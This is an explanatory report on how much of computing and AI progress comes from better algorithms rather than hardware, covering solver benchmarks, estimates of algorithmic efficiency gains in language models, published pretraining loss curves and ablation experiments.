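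The data are better for chess, where programs gained about 50 rating points a year for four decades. Grace's estimates are noisy but consistent with hardware accounting for half of that gain. In 2008, a Swedish rating list moved its programs to computers with twice the processor speed and four times as many cores, and their ratings rose by an average of 120 points. On equivalent hardware, a later version of the best program of 2006 was about 200 points stronger than the original.

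*A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* tested Stockfish, a leading modern chess program, with the computing power of a 1997 desktop computer. Its rating fell from 3,400 to about 3,000, but it would still have been stronger than Kasparov, who lost that year to the supercomputer Deep Blue. *Measuring hardware overhang* estimates that Stockfish could match Deep Blue on an ordinary PC from 1994. By this measure, chess had a hardware overhang of about ten years. But programs that rely on neural networks lose more strength on slow machines, so the result may not hold for the software that now matters most in AI.

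### How problem size changes the result

A better algorithm often has no fixed speed-up. Sorting a list is a simple example. Bubble sort repeatedly passes through the list and swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order, which takes about n² steps for n items. Merge sort divides the list into halves, then divides those, until each piece holds one item. It then merges the pieces in order. Reaching single items takes about log₂ n rounds of halving, and each round of merging takes about n steps, for a total of n log₂ n. The gain from switching to merge sort is therefore:

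n² ÷ (n log₂ n) = n ÷ log₂ n

| Items in the list | Steps with n² | Steps with n log₂ n | Gain | Years for hardware to match it, doubling every two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁶ | 10⁴ | 100× | 13 |
| 1 million | 10¹² | 2 × 10⁷ | 50,000× | 31 |
| 1 billion | 10¹⁸ | 3 × 10¹⁰ | 33 million× | 50 |

The better algorithm also makes faster hardware more useful. Suppose a computer that could perform 10¹² steps in the available time becomes 100 times faster. It can now sort a list ten times as long as before with bubble sort, or about 84 times as long with merge sort. Faster computers also encourage people to take on bigger problems, where better algorithms have a larger advantage, so part of what looks like algorithmic progress depends on hardware progress.

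### How often algorithms beat hardware

Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, criticised the president's council for generalising from a single problem, linear programming, and attempted a broader survey. They took 113 families of algorithms from 57 textbooks, grouping methods that solve the same problem, and traced their history through more than 1,137 research papers. For each family, they calculated how much the number of steps had fallen since the first known method, then compared the yearly rate of improvement with the growth in processor performance.

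| Problem size (n) | Median improvement per year | Families that outpaced hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

The median algorithm family improved faster than hardware only when n reached about a trillion. Just under half of the families barely improved at any of the sizes in the table. But 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year, typically because someone replaced a method that took exponentially many steps as n grew with a method whose number of steps grew much more slowly.

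Algorithms do not typically outpace hardware, even for problems with a billion items. But among the algorithm families that improved appreciably, about a third outpaced hardware at a problem size of a thousand, a little under 60% at a million, and over 80% at a billion.

The stronger claim is popular partly because people choose their examples after seeing the results. They are more likely to mention a problem that became 43,000 times easier than an algorithm that has stayed the same since 1960. They may also want research funding. The council's report called for more federal investment in computing research, and Grace suspected a similar motive behind the physics examples, which came from a report promoting large simulations.

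Grace trusted competitions more than retrospective surveys, because the organisers choose the problems before anyone knows which ones algorithms will get better at solving. In SAT competitions between 2007 and 2011, performance rose by only 5% to 15% a year, slower than the roughly 22% that Coyle and Hampton found for processors. A retrospective survey of SAT shows much faster progress. One of its problems took a 1994 solver 311 seconds and a 1996 solver 0.02 seconds, though the two may have run on different hardware.

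Sherry and Thompson's method avoids this bias but introduces others. They counted only exact methods, which leaves out the methods, common in practice, that find good but imperfect answers. They also counted only improvements in how the number of steps grows in the worst case. CPLEX's 43,500-fold gain on the planning problem would count as no progress, because the program still used Dantzig's method. On the other hand, some improvements are useful only in theory. For example, the theoretically fastest known ways of multiplying large grids of numbers have so much overhead that nobody uses them. Sherry and Thompson checked the 65% of families where they could reconstruct the full number of steps, and found that such overhead rarely changed the results.

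*Algorithm Improvement* (2022), a talk on the same research, reports that nearly two-thirds of these problem families already have an algorithm whose number of steps grows as slowly as is mathematically possible. Neither people nor machines can sustain past rates of improvement on those problems.

### Programs designed for the hardware of their day

Even a careful experiment cannot fully separate the effects of software and hardware, because programmers write for the machines they have. MapleSat19 won a major SAT contest in 2019 and was the best solver on the new computer, but it was the worst of the three new solvers on the old one. Fichte and colleagues suspect that its designers tuned it to modern hardware.

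Koch and colleagues explain that a solver from 2001 cannot use the extra cores of a modern chip, most of its new instructions or more than four gigabytes of memory. Their test of old code therefore measured only the hardware progress that such code could use. The new solvers could run on up to eight cores, and any benefit from this counted as an algorithmic gain. The factor of 50 for algorithms therefore includes some hardware progress that the factor of 20 for hardware leaves out.

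Hardware also helps people discover algorithms. *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms* suggests that there may always be plenty of decent ideas for better algorithms, most of which are hard to explore on the computers available. Each new generation of hardware lets researchers try more of them, which would explain why progress in hardware and progress in algorithms are so often about equal. In chess, for example, Robert Houdart, who wrote the leading program of 2013, said that fans had donated hardware for testing it. A computer from 1994 could run Stockfish well enough to match a world champion, but a programmer at the time may not have had enough computing power to develop it.

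The evidence for this explanation is mixed. If it is right, algorithms should improve more slowly when hardware does. Progress in linear programming did stall around when clock speeds stopped rising, though the field was also mature by then. Solvers for mixed-integer programs kept improving by about 22% a year between 2001 and 2020, while the hardware gain that old code could use was only 16% a year. As of 2020, none of the leading solvers used GPUs, which are poorly suited to calculations where most of the numbers are zero. *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* (Huang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent shift towards parallel computing, GPUs and AI.

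### Classical algorithms and machine learning

Sherry and Thompson suggest that better algorithms have been especially important in machine learning because it uses very large datasets. Their figures are weak evidence for this. In sorting, n is the length of the list, and mathematicians can prove how the number of steps grows with n. There is no comparable formula for the number of steps needed to train a neural network to a given level of intelligence. The benefits of some innovations do depend on scale, but researchers have to identify these innovations by experiment.

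Progress is also harder to measure in AI. Sorting programs can be compared by running time alone because they produce the same list, but AI models produce different answers, so researchers must first decide what counts as equal capability. They usually pick a level that some model has already reached, as *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* did with AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network. This method doesn't count improvements that make previously impossible tasks possible, which were the greatest benefit of better software in mixed-integer programming.

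The dependence between hardware and software probably carries over best. In 2012, Geoffrey Hinton's team won an image-recognition contest with an error rate of 15%, while everyone else had about 25%. Yann LeCun, who had helped develop the kind of network they used, told a correspondent that the method was old. In his view, the team succeeded because its very efficient GPU program could train a large network in about a week, which left time to try many small improvements. The same method would have shown little promise on the computers of the 1990s. Grace's survey, published the following year, found steeply diminishing gains in machine-learning accuracy, just as this combination of old algorithms and new chips was about to transform the field.

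## Estimates of algorithmic progress from released AI models

Running an old solver on a new computer takes hours, but the equivalent test for AI would mean training an old design at modern scale, which can cost millions of dollars. Researchers therefore mostly study models that companies have already released, and estimate the rate of algorithmic progress from each model's training compute, capability and release date.

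### Two ways to estimate the rate

The tracking method fixes a level of capability and follows the lowest training compute of any model that has reached it. If this minimum falls by a factor of R in m months, then:

compute efficiency gain per year = R^(12/m)

For example, the Chinese company Alibaba released a language model called Qwen2.5-72B. About seven and a half months later, it released a smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which was more capable and took roughly a tenth as much training compute. A tenfold fall in 7.5 months equals 10^(12/7.5), or about 40× a year. One pair of models is weak evidence, so researchers fit a line through all the record-setting models at each capability level and then average over many levels, but each line usually has only a handful of points. Anson Ho of Epoch AI mentions results as absurd as 30,000× a year in the newsletter essay on software progress.

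The statistical method fits an equation to all the models at once. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses this one:

C = k × ln(F) + b

Here C is a model's capability, F is its training compute in FLOP, and k is the amount of capability that a given proportional increase in compute buys. The last term, b, is the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises while C stays the same, ln(F) must fall by the rise in b divided by k. The compute needed therefore falls each year by a factor of:

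e^(yearly rise in b ÷ k)

To measure capability, Epoch AI combined 1,324 scores that 179 models had obtained on 38 benchmarks. The researchers then needed k, which is hard to find because newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms. They solved this by comparing models of different sizes that a developer had trained with the same recipe. Only three families had enough data, all from Meta: LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models each. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of each period, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the calculation is:

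0.297 ÷ 0.168 = 1.77, and e^1.77 ≈ 6

The compute needed for a given capability thus fell about sixfold each year. Leading models gained 0.55 units of capability a year, of which better algorithms account for 0.297, or 54%. The other 0.253 units would require training compute to grow by a factor of e^(0.253 ÷ 0.168), or 4.5, each year. The result is more credible because this is close to the fivefold annual growth found by other methods.

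The weak point of this method is the value of k, which differs between model families. The original LLaMA models give an estimate of algorithmic progress of 5× a year, LLaMA 2 gives 4×, and LLaMA 3.1 gives 20×. The LLaMA 3.1 estimate is higher because compute seems to have improved those models less, which leaves more of the improvement to be explained by algorithms. Epoch AI could not explain why this family differed and trusted its result least. With statistical uncertainty included, the estimates range from 1× to 50× a year, so the data do not quite rule out the possibility that algorithms made no progress.

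### The estimates from 2020 to 2026

The first estimates concern image recognition and are now mainly of historical interest. In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI used the tracking method in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet had fallen 44-fold in seven years, or 1.7× a year. Moore's law would have reduced the cost only 11-fold over the same period. In 2022, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu used the statistical method and found that the compute needed halved about every nine months, or fell 2.5× a year. They estimated that algorithms had contributed about as much as compute.

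Ho and colleagues extended this work to language models in 2024. They studied models from 2012 to 2023 and measured how well each predicted text. The compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, which means it fell by a factor of 2.8 a year. The widely used figure of 3× a year comes from this estimate. They also found that growth in compute had contributed more to performance than better algorithms had.

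All three studies came before reasoning models, and later estimates are higher. Besides its main figure of 6× a year, the *Rosetta Stone* study gives 9× for models with the best algorithms of their time, rather than the most capable models. The most capable models don't always have the best algorithms, because a company can make up for mediocre algorithms by spending enough on compute.

The highest estimate comes from a December 2025 analysis that applied the tracking method to models from 2023 to 2025. It combined public estimates of training compute with a ten-benchmark index from the firm Artificial Analysis. The median across capability levels was 16× a year, which means the compute needed for a given capability halves every three months. A weighted average was 57× a year, often rounded to 60×.

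This analysis measured catch-up, or how quickly other developers can reproduce a capability with less compute once someone has reached it. Catch-up is easier than advancing the frontier because followers know the goal is achievable, may learn how the leader reached it, and can train on the leader's outputs. A software intelligence explosion depends instead on how much the leading models would improve each year if their developers had no additional compute, and the catch-up rate is an uncertain guide to that.

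Critics also doubted the number. The rates for individual capability levels ranged from about 2× to 30,000× a year, although nobody thinks that progress differs so much between neighbouring levels. One critic suspected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, two models known for using a great deal of compute, had set the starting points too high, but removing both only lowered the average from 57× to 44× and left the median at 16×. A more basic problem is that the tracking method always selects the model with the least compute, so a model whose compute has been underestimated is likely to set the record. An early version of the analysis gave 200× a year because of a few such mistakes.

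The disagreement was smaller than it first appeared, since both central estimates were far above 3× a year. The analysis's final estimate, which took other evidence into account, was a catch-up rate of 20× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×. When asked for a forecast on the same benchmarks, the critic expected a fall of about 13× over the following year.

Ho reviewed the whole literature in the 2026 essay for Epoch AI and found estimates from 1.1× to 300× a year for pretraining alone. He called the evidence "pretty shoddy" but thought it unlikely that different approaches all pointed to rapid progress by coincidence. One estimate that needs little statistics uses OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, which took about as much training compute as GPT-3 had in 2020 but does far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Comparing it with the scores that other GPT models got for their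 compute gives a gain of 2× to 5× a year. Ho's best guess, counting all stages of training, was 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×.

The table compares the estimates with past progress in hardware. Its last column shows how long AI chips would take to make an equal gain in computing per dollar, at a growth rate of 49% a year.

| Published | Models | Measure of capability | Gain per year | Range | Years for chips to match one year's gain |
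|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Image recognition | Matching AlexNet | 1.7× | None given | 1.3 |
| 2022 | Image recognition | Accuracy | 2.5× | 1.4× to 8× | 2.3 |
| 2024 | Language models, 2012 to 2023 | Text prediction | 2.8× | 1.8× to 5.3× | 2.6 |
| December 2025 | Most capable language models | 38 benchmarks | 6× | 1× to 50× | 4.5 |
| December 2025 | Language models catching up | 10 benchmarks | 20× | 2× to 200× | 7.5 |
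| 2026 | Ho's overall judgement | All available evidence | 10× | 2× to 50× | 5.8 |

Every central estimate of algorithmic progress exceeds the rate at which chips improve per dollar, so better algorithms have almost certainly contributed more to recent AI than Moore's law. The contributions of algorithms and training compute are much closer, because developers have also increased their spending on compute. If training compute grew fivefold a year, algorithms account for 41% of the growth in effective compute if algorithmic progress was 3× a year, 53% if it was 6× and 59% if it was 10×. Over Ho's interval, their share ranges from 30% to 71%.

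Ho was also suspicious of his own figure. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a gain of 10× a year implies that DeepSeek-V3's methods are about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, yet the two designs are fairly similar. Better data and innovations that work best at large scale may explain the difference, and training experiments can test both explanations.

### Computing power that the estimates leave out

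Most datasets count only the compute used for pretraining, because companies seldom reveal how much they used for reinforcement learning. Suppose a new model uses 10²⁴ FLOP for pretraining and another 10²⁴ for reinforcement learning, and performs as well as an old-style model would have with 10²⁵ FLOP of pretraining alone. Counting only pretraining gives a tenfold gain, but the true gain is fivefold. The error was probably small for most models in the catch-up analysis, whose post-training likely took less than a tenth as much compute as their pretraining. It is larger for models such as Grok 4, whose developer used a lot of compute for post-training.

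Reasoning models cause a similar problem after training, because part of their benchmark scores comes from the extra compute they use for each question. Qwen3-30B-A3B needed a tenth of its predecessor's training compute but was more expensive to run, because it wrote much longer answers. Counting only training compute makes the whole reduction look like the result of better algorithms.

Prices provide one check because they reflect the computing used for each answer. Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5× to 10× a year. They then looked only at open models, where competition keeps profit margins low, and removed the effect of cheaper hardware. This left an algorithmic gain of about 3× a year. This figure measures how efficiently models run, not how efficiently they are trained, but it suggests that the highest estimates of algorithmic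 progress in training partly reflect a shift of computing from training to use.

Distillation, in which a new model learns from the outputs of a stronger one, hides the compute used to train the stronger model, as it did with DistilBERT. Epoch AI tried to exclude distilled models for this reason, although developers often don't disclose whether they used the technique. The catch-up analysis included them, which is reasonable for its purpose because a follower can save compute by learning from existing models. To do the same, a company at the frontier would first have to train a larger model of its own.

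### Companies with different algorithms

Some developers have better algorithms than others at any given time, but the 2024 study assumed that all developers' algorithms were equally good. According to Ho's essay for Epoch AI, the researcher Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could make the estimate much too high or much too low.

Suppose one company trains a model with ten times as much compute as its rival and uses methods that are three times as efficient, so its effective compute is 30 times as large. A statistician who assumes that the two companies' methods are equally efficient will attribute the whole difference in capability to the tenfold difference in compute, and will therefore overestimate how much compute helps. The next year, the rival makes its own methods three times as efficient without using more compute. The statistician will calculate that 2.1 times as much compute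 would have produced the same improvement, and will report a gain of 2.1× instead of 3×. The error would go the other way if the company with more compute had the less efficient methods.

If the company with more chips instead has methods only a third as efficient as its rival's, compute seems to help very little. The rival's threefold improvement then seems equivalent to an eightfold increase in compute, so the statistician reports 8×.

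In Whitfill's example, the true growth rate was as little as a ninth of the published one. If that ratio applies to the number of doublings per year, 2.8× a year would fall to about 1.12×, which is slower than chips improve. Ho called this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". The *Rosetta Stone* method is less vulnerable because it measures the effect of compute only within families of models that share a recipe. But its estimate holds for the whole industry only if 12 models from one company are typical.

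### Benchmark targeting

Once a benchmark becomes popular, developers prepare their models for it, and its questions may leak into the training data. Newer models may therefore score higher without improving as much at other work. The index in the catch-up analysis also gives much weight to tasks that involve using software tools, which almost nobody trained models for in 2023. The gains since then would look smaller on the tests used in 2023.

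Developers also concentrate on different skills. Epoch AI found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher on a programming benchmark than expected from its general capability, while several Claude models scored lower than expected on a benchmark that uses images. A single capability score averages over these differences, so a change in which skills developers prioritize can look like a change in how efficiently they train models.

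Ho thought that benchmark targeting should make people only slightly more sceptical, because models also improve at tasks outside the benchmarks. Measuring pretraining loss avoids much of the problem, since nobody can do well on a text prediction test by practising one kind of question, but companies have kept their loss figures secret.

### The loss curves of OpenAI and Anthropic

That changed in November 2026, when Pachocki (2026) published the losses of OpenAI's models back to GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, argued that training amounts to building a text compressor, and that developers should use the compressor's quality as a common measure of progress. The losses are log-perplexities, which are lower when the model assigns a higher probability to the text that comes next. If the logarithm is the natural one, a value of 0.91 means that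 the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between about 2.5 equally likely options.

GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). In Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2's loss was only a little lower than GPT-4's had been almost three years earlier. He concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning.

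Two weeks later, Kaplan released the equivalent figures for Claude. The table gives some of both companies' values, as reported by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The companies measure loss on different texts, so losses can be compared only between models from the same company. The capability scores come from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

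| Developer | Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| OpenAI | o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic | Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

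From GPT-4o to o3, capability rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of this gain to reinforcement learning, which comes after the training stage that the loss measures. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but was less capable. An estimate of algorithmic progress based on loss would miss the move to reasoning models. An estimate based on benchmarks would include that move, but would overstate the gain if it left out the compute used for reinforcement learning. This helps explain why the 2024 estimate, which used text prediction, is lower than the later ones, which used benchmarks.

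In 2026, OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall faster. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data on behalf of METR. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. This change does not by itself show that pretraining research became seven times as productive, whether because AI was doing much of it or for some other reason.

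The sudden drop may have a more ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) recalls that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining. Around March 2026 it finished a model that its president, Greg Brockman, described as the result of two years of research. On this account, the company fixed its problem, applied all the saved-up improvements at once, and then trained on computing power it had previously been unable to use. The drop would then come from combining old ideas with more hardware, and would be weak evidence of the current pace of research.

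Anthropic's figures give some support to this reading. Its models' loss fell by 0.020 a year between Claude 1 in March 2023 and Mythos Preview in April 2026, then by 0.043 a year between Mythos Preview and the unreleased model of November. The rate therefore rose by a factor of about two rather than seven, and even this is slightly exaggerated because the comparison ends with a model that is not yet public. 机器之心 also report METR's finding that the improvement in OpenAI's capability scores accelerated much less than the fall in its loss. Measurement error could also explain part of the drop, since OpenAI tested its models on a small sample of its own code and changed how it splits text into pieces between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz thinks such an error is unlikely to account for the shape of the curve.

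Neither curve alone shows the rate of algorithmic progress. A model can have a lower loss because its developer used better methods or more compute, and neither company published the compute used for each model.

### Claude's training compute and the effect of wrong estimates

Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took much less. Kaplan, one of the company's founders, concluded that algorithms had accounted for most of the recent growth in capability. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026) reports similar remarks by Sam McCandlish, another founder. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, though he cannot see their data.

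According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the limit covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, so the usual objection that post-training is uncounted does not apply. But a reply to that post notes that "most" models could exclude the largest and most capable ones, such as Mythos and Fable. The total also leaves out experiments and the generation of synthetic training data. Kaplan acknowledges that these need a great deal of computing power, and calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

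Anthropic had corrected an outside estimate that was too high before. In 2025, the business professor Ethan Mollick described Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a 10²⁶ FLOP model. The programmer Simon Willison recorded that Anthropic then told Mollick it was not, and that it had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

Wrong estimates of compute lead to wrong estimates of algorithmic progress, because researchers credit algorithms with whatever progress compute does not explain. Suppose an old model took 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and matching a new model's performance with the old methods would take 3 × 10²⁶. Outsiders believe the new model took 10²⁶ FLOP, so they infer that compute grew tenfold and algorithms improved threefold. If it really took 3 × 10²⁵, compute grew threefold and algorithms improved tenfold. Algorithms would then account for 68% of the progress, but the outsiders would estimate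 32%.

The error depends on which models the outsiders get wrong. If they overestimate every model's compute by the same factor, the estimated rate of progress stays the same, because only the ratios between models matter. If they overestimate mainly the recent models, they understate algorithmic progress. The tracking method can also overstate progress. If the compute estimate for the first model to reach some level of capability is three times too high, the later fall in compute will look three times too large.

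OpenAI used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train GPT-3 in 2020. At fivefold growth a year, the largest training runs would have reached about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by 2026, which is 50 times the 10²⁶ FLOP limit for most Claude models. Growth from GPT-3 to that limit is only 2.6× a year. In the *Rosetta Stone* equation, a gain of 0.55 units of capability a year corresponds to 26× growth in effective compute. If training compute accounts for 2.6× of that, algorithms must account for the other 10×, and their share rises from 54% to 70%. This rough calculation combines models from two companies and assumes that the capability trend to 2025 continued, so it is only an illustration. It shows that Anthropic's disclosure, if it is typical of leading models, supports the higher estimates of algorithmic progress rather than 3× a year.

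AI companies can estimate algorithmic progress better than outsiders because they know their own compute and can test how well older methods scale. Davidson suspects that rumours of internal gains of 10× a year come from such estimates, and illustrates the likely calculation with invented figures. A company trains its 2026 model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and estimates that its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match it, a gain of 3.3×. The company could instead train a smaller model with the 2026 methods and only the 10²⁵ FLOP that it used in 2025. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that model, the gain is 2.5×. The lower figure is the relevant one for a software intelligence explosion, in which compute hardly grows.

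## Training experiments that isolate the source of efficiency gains

Released models differ in design, data and training compute all at once, so statistics can only suggest which difference made one better than another. In an experiment, researchers can change a single part, retrain the model and measure how much compute it needs to reach the same loss. They call this an ablation when they remove an innovation or restore its predecessor. The method requires training many models, so people outside the largest companies use very small ones. The main dispute is over whether their results hold at full size.

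### Ablations of a small Transformer

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the innovations behind the 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues, which implies that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They began with a 3.6-million-parameter Transformer, the 2017 network design behind almost all current language models. Its central step, attention, lets the model weigh all the earlier pieces of a text when it predicts the next one.

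The researchers replaced modern components with older ones, one at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, which even the worst version could achieve.

| Old component | New component | What it does | Gain from the new one |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | AdamW | Decides how far to adjust each parameter after a batch | 1.87× |
| Normalisation after each step | Normalisation before each step | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range | 1.87× |
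| Sinusoidal encoding | Rotary encoding | Tells the model where each word stands in the text | 1.44× |
| GeLU | SwiGLU | Transforms the numbers within each layer | 1.17× |
| Older learning-rate schedules | Cosine decay | Makes the adjustments smaller as training goes on | Under 1.05× |

These gains do not simply multiply. Gundlach and colleagues reversed all the changes except the optimiser (the first row) in one "retro" Transformer. Based on the separate results, it should have needed 3.43 times as much compute as the modern one. It needed only 1.33 times as much, or 2.7 times by a cruder comparison of single training runs. They attribute this to parts designed in the same period working better together, so one old part in a modern network can do more harm than a full set of old parts. They also found that the papers introducing an innovation usually report larger gains than later tests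 do. Multiplying the published gains will therefore overestimate the total.

Replacing the Transformer with the kind of network used before it reduced efficiency by a factor of only 6.3. Published estimates for innovations the researchers could not test are 2× for Mixture of Experts, 3× for better datasets and 1.6× for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplied together, the four factors give about 60×, which leaves a factor of more than 350 unexplained.

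### How the Transformer's lead grows with compute

The older network was the LSTM (long short-term memory), which reads a text one piece at a time and carries forward a running summary. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs with 1.6 to 11 million parameters and Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million, and put equal effort into tuning each. The Transformer's efficiency gain over the LSTM rose from 6.3× at about 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26× at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

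On a log-log graph of loss against training compute, the modern and retro Transformers form roughly parallel lines. But the Transformer's line falls more steeply than the LSTM's, so the gap between them starts small and widens as compute grows.

If a company adopted the Transformer and then only made its training runs larger, it would move down the Transformer's steep line, further from the LSTM's each year. Its methods would seem to keep improving relative to the LSTM, as in Davidson's hypothetical example. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of Transformers with an unchanging design would seem to improve by 63% a year relative to LSTMs and by 0% relative to earlier Transformers.

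The two measured gains imply that the Transformer's advantage grows 2.6-fold with each tenfold increase in compute. Extending that trend gives:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Gain of the Transformer over the LSTM | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 6.3× | Measured |
| 3 × 10¹⁶ | 26× | Measured |
| 10¹⁸ | 110× | Extrapolated |
| 10²⁰ | 760× | Extrapolated |
| 10²³ | 14,000× | Extrapolated |

The other scale-dependent innovation is a better way to divide compute between a larger model and more text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most of any extra compute on a larger model. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues showed, with a model called Chinchilla, that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much compute the earlier rule wastes by assuming that the Chinchilla rule is right, not by running an experiment. The waste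 is small in the range Kaplan studied, but it reaches a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the size of leading training runs in 2023, and nearly 10 at 2 × 10²³.

For 2023, the full calculation is:

725 (LSTM to early Transformer) × 3.7 (Chinchilla) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 7,000

The total in the paper is 6,930×, or 2.2× a year, about a third of the 22,000× that needed explaining. At 2 × 10²³ FLOP, the total is 21,400×, and the two scale-dependent innovations account for 91% of it, measured in doublings. A revised version lowers the total for 2023 to 3,360×, or 2.1× a year, and the two innovations' share to 88%. The revision's sensitivity tests give totals from 485× to 35,860×. The size of the gain is therefore very uncertain, but the two innovations account for most of it in both versions.

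Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* shows that if training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP instead of growing, the 21,400× gain would have been only 155×, and efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every seven. Almost all of the 155× still comes from replacing the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues write that progress at 10¹⁸ FLOP was only about 20×, less than the 32× that Moore's law gives in a decade, but this is hard to reconcile with their own measurements, which imply more than 100× for the Transformer alone.

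Mixture of Experts may also be a scale-dependent innovation. Gundlach and colleagues treat its efficiency gain as a constant factor of 2, while Forethought cites one study that found a gain of 7× at 10²² FLOP and another that found 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP. In both studies, the gain kept rising with compute, but their estimates differ too much to establish how quickly.

### A test at two model sizes

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, divided innovations into those that help at every scale and those that help mainly at large scale. They then trained GPT-2-style models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters to test this division.

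| Innovation | Expected to depend on scale? | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | No | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary encoding | No | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| Both, plus FlashAttention (a faster way to compute attention) | No | 3.48× | 1.80× |
| Multi-query attention | Yes | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | Yes | 0.52× | 0.96× |

The last two methods reduce the computation attention needs by sharing or skipping some of its calculations. They made the small model less efficient and left the larger one's efficiency roughly unchanged, which Sanderson and colleagues took as support for their division. This support is weak because two sizes that differ by a factor of about two cannot establish a trend, and neither method showed a gain at either size. The figures for the larger model are also inconsistent with the reported losses, because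 both methods finished with a lower loss than the baseline, which by the paper's definition should give a gain above 1.

The combined gain from the other innovations fell by half in the larger model. If that decline continued with scale, they would contribute little to a frontier model. Sanderson and colleagues nevertheless concluded that AI would keep improving if the world's computing power were frozen, since some innovations work on small budgets. Their experiment supports that claim for one round of known improvements, but provides little evidence about how long researchers would keep finding new ones.

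### Better data

Beren (2025) attributes most of the measured gains to training data in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, but sees signs that new network designs and optimisers were starting to contribute more. Neither experiment above could test this, because both trained every model on the same text. Losses measured on different texts are also not comparable.

An experiment published in September 2026 varied both the model recipe and the training text, and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the experimenters chose one openly published recipe, from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and one public collection of text. The 2019 collection contained web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 collection came from scrapes of the whole web, filtered by a program trained to recognise useful pages. The experimenters then trained models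 using combinations of these recipes and collections, with compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP.

At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and six years of better model recipes cut it by 3.7. Measured in doublings, data accounts for about two-thirds of the two gains combined. The experimenters judged the two kinds of gain to be mostly independent, because adding their separate effects explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. Yet multiplying the separate gains would give 44×, and changing both together improved efficiency by only 1.57× a year, or about 15× over the six years, so a better recipe added little on these benchmarks once the data was good.

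The figure of 12 is probably specific to small models and easy questions. Useless text does more harm to a small model because it has little capacity. Large models need so much text that strict filtering would mean training them on the same pages many times. Forethought cites a paper which found that with enough compute, not filtering at all works best. The figure also depends on the benchmarks. Training on the Pile, a varied collection that includes scientific papers, computer code and patents, gave worse results than training on the 2019 web pages, probably because the benchmarks consist mostly of multiple-choice questions in ordinary English.

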